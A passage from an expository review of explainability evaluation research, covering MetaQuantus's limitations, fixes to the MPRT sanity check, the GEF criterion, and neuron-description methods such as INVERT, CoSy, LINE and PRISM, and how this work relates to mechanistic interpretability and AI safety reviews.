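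The ranking test for disruptive noise depends on another debatable assumption, that an explanation must score worse once the noise has changed the network's prediction. But MetaQuantus produces a new explanation for the altered network, which may be just as faithful to that network as the old explanation was to the original. In that case, a valid faithfulness metric need not give a lower score. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the assumption may not always hold and that they do not expect real metrics to score close to 1 on this test.

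They also acknowledge the larger limitation that a reliable metric need not be valid. Their own experiment with settings illustrates this. They ran Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet with twelve combinations of settings. The combination with the highest final score replaced 102 pixels at a time with the mean value, but all twelve had similar results. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that such choices can nevertheless change which explanation method ranks first. Two settings can therefore be equally reliable and still favour different explanations, and MetaQuantus provides no basis for choosing between them.

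Later work describes faults that a reliability test could miss. According to *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (2026), blanking out pixels often produces images unlike anything in the training data, which can distort the network's behaviour. A metric could measure that distorted behaviour consistently. The paper instead fills the gaps with realistic content from an image-generating model.

*Position*, which calls for formal definitions of a correct explanation, argues that popular faithfulness metrics give high scores to explanations that mark inputs unrelated to what the model predicts. For example, one microphone might record a voice plus background noise while a second records only the noise. A model can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. It therefore relies on the second recording, which contains no information about the voice, and a faithfulness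 metric will give a high score to an explanation that marks it. That score is right if the explanation is supposed to describe the model, but misleading if someone uses the explanation to learn where the voice is. Metrics designed for either purpose could pass MetaQuantus, so people must first decide what they want the explanation to tell them.

### Repairing one metric and proposing another

The lab next worked on one metric from its list, the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). MPRT randomises a network's weights, produces a new heat map and measures how similar it is to the old one. High similarity counts against the explanation method, because the heat map has hardly changed even though the network has lost everything it had learned. MPRT was widely used, but several groups had found factors that distorted its results, and it scored worse than Random Logit on all three smaller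 datasets in the MetaQuantus experiments.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes to MPRT. Smooth MPRT averages over repeated samples to reduce noise. Otherwise, a noisy heat map may look very different after the scrambling simply because the noise has changed, and so pass the test for the wrong reason. Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. The same team wrote in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) that this avoids the need for "biased similarity measurements". But it adds the assumption that a scrambled network should have a more complex explanation than a trained one.

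*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) describes existing evaluation methods as fragmented, hard to calibrate and short of theory, and proposes a single criterion to unify them, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). The more a disturbance changes what the model does, the more it should change the explanation. MetaQuantus applied a similar principle to metrics, but it used a cut-off between minor and disruptive changes, which GEF does not need.

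GEF measures the size of these changes using differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to take account of how the model and the explanation method respond. Straight-line distance would treat two equally long steps in a network's weights as the same, even if one barely changed the network's behaviour and the other ruined it.

Hedström and colleagues tested GEF on text, images and tables, whereas the MetaQuantus experiments had covered only image classification. Besides heat maps, they compared pictures of what parts of a network respond to, explanations written by large language models, and sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This makes GEF relevant to people who study the internals of language models, and the paper includes the AI safety community in its intended audience.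 But GEF also has no ground truth to be checked against, so its own validity remains an open question.

### Who uses MetaQuantus, and what others built

MetaQuantus appears to have little outside use. Its Ecosyste.ms code index entry, *metaquantus*, lists one fork, 31 downloads in a month and 38 stars, compared with 631 stars for Quantus. Hedström made all 124 recorded changes to the code and opened every listed issue and pull request. The index lists no other software that depends on the package.

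That last figure is not quite right, because the code for GEF requires MetaQuantus. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Task-agnostic Interpretability Evaluator*, the GEF team used it for their benchmarking. So the count can miss users, although in this case the user is the lab itself. The numbers are also low partly because only people who design or compare metrics need to test one, while anyone who proposes an explanation method needs a metric. The paper may have influenced researchers who never installed the software.

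Duan, Li and colleagues, mostly at Zhejiang University, examined the same disagreements with their own tests in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024). They applied eight attribution methods to 13 pairings of a network with an image dataset, testing each pairing once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. The ranking of the methods often differed across these 26 cases. It was much more stable across versions of one network saved at different points in its training.

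Their remedy, Meta-Rank, combines the rankings. For each pair of methods p and q, it takes the share P of cases in which p beats q and converts it into a difference between their scores κ:

κ_p − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) )

If a method wins 20 of the 26 cases against a rival, its score should be log(20/6), or about 1.2, higher than the rival's. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so the eight scores usually can't match all 28 differences exactly.

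Meta-Rank is closer to the Mean Resilience Rank of Wickstrøm and colleagues than to MetaQuantus, because it ultimately ranks explanation methods, not metrics. If its rankings differ between networks, that alone doesn't show that a metric is at fault, since different attribution methods may really work better on different networks. MetaQuantus isolates the metric better because its minor noise leaves the prediction unchanged. But Duan and colleagues tested a much wider range of networks and realistic datasets, which is more useful to someone choosing an attribution method.

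*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applies a similar idea to reading a model's neurons. The measuring instrument must go through nine checks on the particular model before anyone interprets the results. Two are pass-or-fail tests of whether the readings differ from what arithmetic or random sampling alone would produce. The other seven measure how far the results depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and researchers report them as limits on their conclusions. The paper does not appear to use MetaQuantus, and it handles failure differently. In MetaQuantus, a constant metric still scores 0.5 because its perfect steadiness offsets its complete lack of reaction. If an instrument fails either pass-or-fail test in *Calibrated concept profiles*, researchers should not use its readings, however well it does on the other checks.

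## Describing single neurons, and the link to AI safety

Quantus and MetaQuantus mainly test explanations of single outputs. From 2023, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne also worked on neuron descriptions, short texts that state what a neuron responds to across many inputs. Such a description could also have exposed the horse classifier's fault. If a neuron that mattered for the label "horse" had been described as responding to printed lettering, a researcher could have suspected the source tag before drawing any heat map.

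An older way to study a neuron is to look at the pictures that activate it most strongly. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object that this does not scale because someone has to inspect the pictures by hand. The lab's *Gradient Slingshots* also showed that someone can make such pictures misleading. Text descriptions are quicker to read and search, but a wrong one looks just as convincing as a right one.

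### INVERT: choosing a label for a neuron

Network Dissection, a pioneering method from 2017, labelled a neuron by comparing the image regions that activated it with outlines of the objects in each picture. These outlines take a lot of work to produce, whereas INVERT, which Bykov, Kopf, Höhne and two co-authors published in 2023, needs only labelled images. For each concept, INVERT divides the images into those that show it and those that don't, then measures how well the neuron's activation separates the two groups. The concept with the best separation becomes the neuron's label. INVERT can also join concepts with logical operators, as in "horse or zebra".

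The measure of separation is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen image without it. Suppose two horse pictures give activations of 5 and 7, and three pictures without horses give 1, 2 and 6. The horse picture has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to horses would have an AUC of about 0.5.

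INVERT is limited to the labels in its dataset. If the dataset has no label for lettering, INVERT cannot correctly describe a neuron that detects it. Two rival methods can produce a wider range of descriptions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, to pick from a long list of words, while MILAN generates its own phrases. Each method had its own standard of success, so nobody could tell which one described neurons best.

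### CoSy: testing a description with generated images

Kopf and colleagues built CoSy (short for "Concept Synthesis") as a common test. It works in three steps:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model as a prompt, and generate a set of images, for example 50.
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the neuron's activation for each.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

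If A₀ holds the activations for n control images and A₁ those for m generated images, the main score is

AUC = (1 / nm) · Σ_{a ∈ A₀} Σ_{b ∈ A₁} 1[a < b]

The term 1[a < b] equals 1 when the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image, and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs in which the generated image produces the higher activation. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), subtracts the average activation for control images from the average for generated images and divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations. Unlike the AUC, it shows how far apart the two groups are.

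The test depends on the quality of the generated images. Kopf and colleagues compared two image generators and five prompts on 50 ImageNet classes, and kept the combination whose images most resembled real photographs. They found that networks responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to real ones of the same class.

They then tried CoSy on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are known because each one stands for a class such as "coffee mug". On ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, the true labels scored 0.98 on average and randomly chosen labels 0.47. On three other networks, true labels scored 0.99 and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy clearly passes this check, but the check is easy because training pushes each output neuron, unlike neurons deeper inside the network, to respond to a single class. It is also easier to tell a right label from a random one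 than from one that is nearly right.

The main benchmark used 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Four of the networks were trained to recognise objects from ImageNet, and two to recognise scenes from the Places365 dataset. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
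| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT does well here, but Kopf and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour it, because INVERT chooses labels by maximising AUC, which is also one of CoSy's metrics. The warning matters more because three of INVERT's five authors also worked on CoSy. On MAD, which INVERT does not optimise, CLIP-Dissect scores best on five of the six networks. The benchmark therefore doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

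MILAN's scores are close to chance. It tends to produce vague phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw. Kopf and colleagues concede that this probably lowered its scores considerably, but argue that a good explanation should be understandable. That is a fair reply for "nothing", but less so for "white areas", which could be exactly what a neuron detects. The problem is likely to be worst in a network's early layers, where neurons respond to simple things such as edges and colours. All the methods scored lower there, and the test cannot fully separate bad descriptions from concepts that are hard to draw.

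### What an outside team found when it used CoSy

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), who work in Warsaw and have no connection with the lab, used CoSy as the main benchmark for *LINE*, a new method for labelling neurons. A language model proposes a description, an image generator illustrates it, and the neuron's average activation on the images becomes the score. The language model receives the scores and proposes new descriptions to raise them, usually for ten rounds. Averaged over six networks, LINE reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT.

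LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE could be learning what that generator draws well. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked this by giving LINE a different generator. Its CoSy scores fell but stayed above its rivals'. On a second test, which doesn't use generated images, switching generators made no real difference. So part of LINE's lead on CoSy comes from using the same generator as the test.

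That second test has another model rate how well the label fits each image in a dataset, then correlates the ratings with the neuron's activations. It sometimes ranks a different method first. On both networks trained to recognise scenes, LINE has the best AUC, but a method called DnD has the best correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues also criticise AUC because it often reaches its ceiling, where it can't separate good descriptions from better ones. They report that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks another team proposed in 2025.

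INVERT's scores also differ between the two papers. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, its score is 0.96 in the CoSy paper and 0.88 in the LINE paper, and for ResNet18 it is 0.93 and 0.85. Both teams tested the same layer but drew different neurons, 50 in one paper and 100 in the other. That alone is unlikely to lower both averages by 0.08. Some difference in set-up probably contributed, so CoSy scores, like those from Quantus, are safest to compare within a single experiment.

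### PRISM: several descriptions for one feature

CoSy can give a high score to an incomplete description of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a neuron responds equally to horses and to lettering, and four of the 100 control photographs contain lettering. Generated images of horses will activate the neuron more strongly than the 96 photographs without lettering and about half of the four with it. The description "horse" therefore scores about 0.98, even though it omits half of what the neuron responds to.

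Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* by writing five descriptions for each feature, and moved from images to language models. PRISM runs a large collection of web text through the model, keeps 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, and sorts them by meaning into five clusters. A second language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then reads the 20 excerpts in each cluster that activate the feature most strongly, with the most strongly activating words marked, and summarises what they have in common.

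PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another. Low similarity suggests a polysemantic feature, while a feature with a single meaning should get five versions of the same description. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but it turned out to respond to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things. There is little human evidence for the similarity score. One co-author rated six features, and the ratings agreed well with the automatic scores.

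To check the descriptions, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues adapted CoSy to generated text. They compared PRISM with GPT-Explain, OpenAI's 2023 method for describing the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and with Output-Centric, which also uses a feature's effect on the model's output. Both of these methods give one description per feature. The last two columns of the table are for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

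| Average AUC | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE | Gemma Scope SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM scored 0.85 on GPT-2 XL to GPT-Explain's 0.64, but it had five attempts per neuron and GPT-Explain had one. As a check, the team gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons. These wrong descriptions averaged 0.52, close to chance, but the best of each five averaged 0.65. Picking the best of five therefore adds about 0.13 even when all five are wrong, enough to match GPT-Explain's single attempt.

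PRISM's descriptions still contain information, since their best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above the 0.65 for wrong descriptions. But a typical PRISM description, at 0.65, is no better than one from GPT-Explain. The best-of-five score also doesn't support the claim that a neuron has several meanings. If a neuron responds to five things, all five descriptions should score well, so the average should be high too. A fairer comparison would also score the best of five descriptions from GPT-Explain.

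On the SAE features, PRISM has no clear advantage. It ties with Output-Centric on GPT-2 Small and scores 0.54 to Output-Centric's 0.58 on Gemma Scope, with widely overlapping margins of error. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues read the low scores as further evidence that SAEs may not make models easier to interpret. The measure could be partly responsible, because SAE features are inactive most of the time and the formula for AUC gives no credit when a feature is equally inactive on both texts.

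### Whether this is mechanistic interpretability

Kopf and colleagues write that the study of a model's components is often called mechanistic interpretability, and they place neuron descriptions within it. The PRISM paper directly challenges OpenAI's neuron descriptions and cites safety researchers' doubts about SAEs. Hedström also co-wrote *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (2025), which presents a method for correcting a language model's errors by changing its activations as it runs. The method determines when and how strongly to intervene, and leaves the model alone when no improvement can be expected. It corrected errors better than existing steering methods.

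However, neither CoSy nor PRISM presents AI safety as its purpose. Höhne's stated concerns were medicine and autonomous driving, and the CoSy paper names healthcare as an important next application. CoSy and PRISM also don't trace circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls the discovery of circuits the leading task of mechanistic interpretability.

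How much this matters depends on the definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a strict definition with four conditions. An explanation must concern the network itself rather than the larger product built around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, be open to refutation, and follow the causes from beginning to end without gaps.

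A neuron description tested with CoSy meets the first condition. It also meets the demand for refutation, since a low score counts against it, and this is CoSy's main contribution. The neuron certainly exists, though whether the network has anything that corresponds to "horse" is less certain. The description fails on the causal chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanations with merely statistical ones, in which X makes Y more or less likely:

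P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y)

An AUC of 0.96 is a finding of this kind. It means that images matching the description make a high activation more likely.

CoSy could be called an experiment, because the researcher chooses which images the network sees. It gives some evidence that something in the generated images causes the neuron's activation, although these images also differ from the control photographs in style. CoSy does not show how earlier layers compute the activation from the pixels, or what later layers do with it. The CoSy score would be the same if the rest of the network ignored the neuron completely. In the horse classifier, for example, a description could correctly identify a lettering neuron that had no influence on the label.

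Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give three conditions for showing that a network represents a property: the activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and inserting the information where it doesn't belong must cause the network to make errors. CoSy tests only the first. To test the second, a researcher could switch the neuron off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising horses. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove a volcano from a picture, and the activation of a "volcano" neuron dropped almost to zero. This strengthens the evidence for a link between the object and the neuron, but doesn't test the neuron's effect on the output.

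Other definitions are broader. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count Network Dissection, from which INVERT descends, as early work in the field. They divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. INVERT and PRISM belong to the second step and CoSy to the third. But Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish what activates a part from the effects it has later in the network, and the lab's three tools cover only what activates it.

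Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Labelling a neuron "horse" does not do that, but their classification still includes studies of single neurons and studies that only observe a network. The lab's neuron work therefore counts as mechanistic interpretability on the broader definitions. It is preparatory, because knowing what each neuron responds to helps researchers explain how neurons work together.

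### What safety researchers cite, and what they lack

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Its very long reference list has no paper with Höhne, Hedström, Bykov, Kopf, Bareeva, Bommer or Feldhus as first author, so Quantus, MetaQuantus, INVERT, CoSy and PRISM are all missing. The review does cite Network Dissection, MILAN and OpenAI's neuron descriptions, so the lab's papers were not left out for lack of interest in describing neurons. It also cites the 2015 paper on LRP, the heat-map method from Berlin that the lab started from.

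One review is not enough to show that safety researchers in general overlook the lab. *LINE* is a partial counterexample, since its abstract gives AI safety as a reason for interpreting neurons and its experiments rely on CoSy. *LINE* also cites Feldhus and Kopf's survey of concept descriptions as an example of mechanistic interpretability.

The omission is striking because Barez and colleagues complain that the field has no widely accepted standards for evaluation, a problem the lab has worked on since Quantus. Researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct a model's activations and how few features they use, but judge circuits by how much behaviour they cover, so progress is hard to compare. Barez and colleagues rank evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. They also leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective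 ground truth, much as Höhne did for heat maps.

As a remedy, they propose that researchers test five things: whether a method identifies the components that affect the behaviour, how much of the behaviour those components account for, whether the findings survive changes such as a new random seed, whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They also advise researchers to compare every method with random baselines and to report all the results, not only the favourable ones, which is in keeping with the Quantus and MetaQuantus papers.

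CoSy is closest to the last of the five parts, though it fits none of them exactly. In that part, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether different annotators, human or machine, describe an SAE feature consistently. But annotators can agree on a wrong description, especially if they have all seen the same few examples. A test that generates new examples from the description and measures the feature's response could catch such an error.
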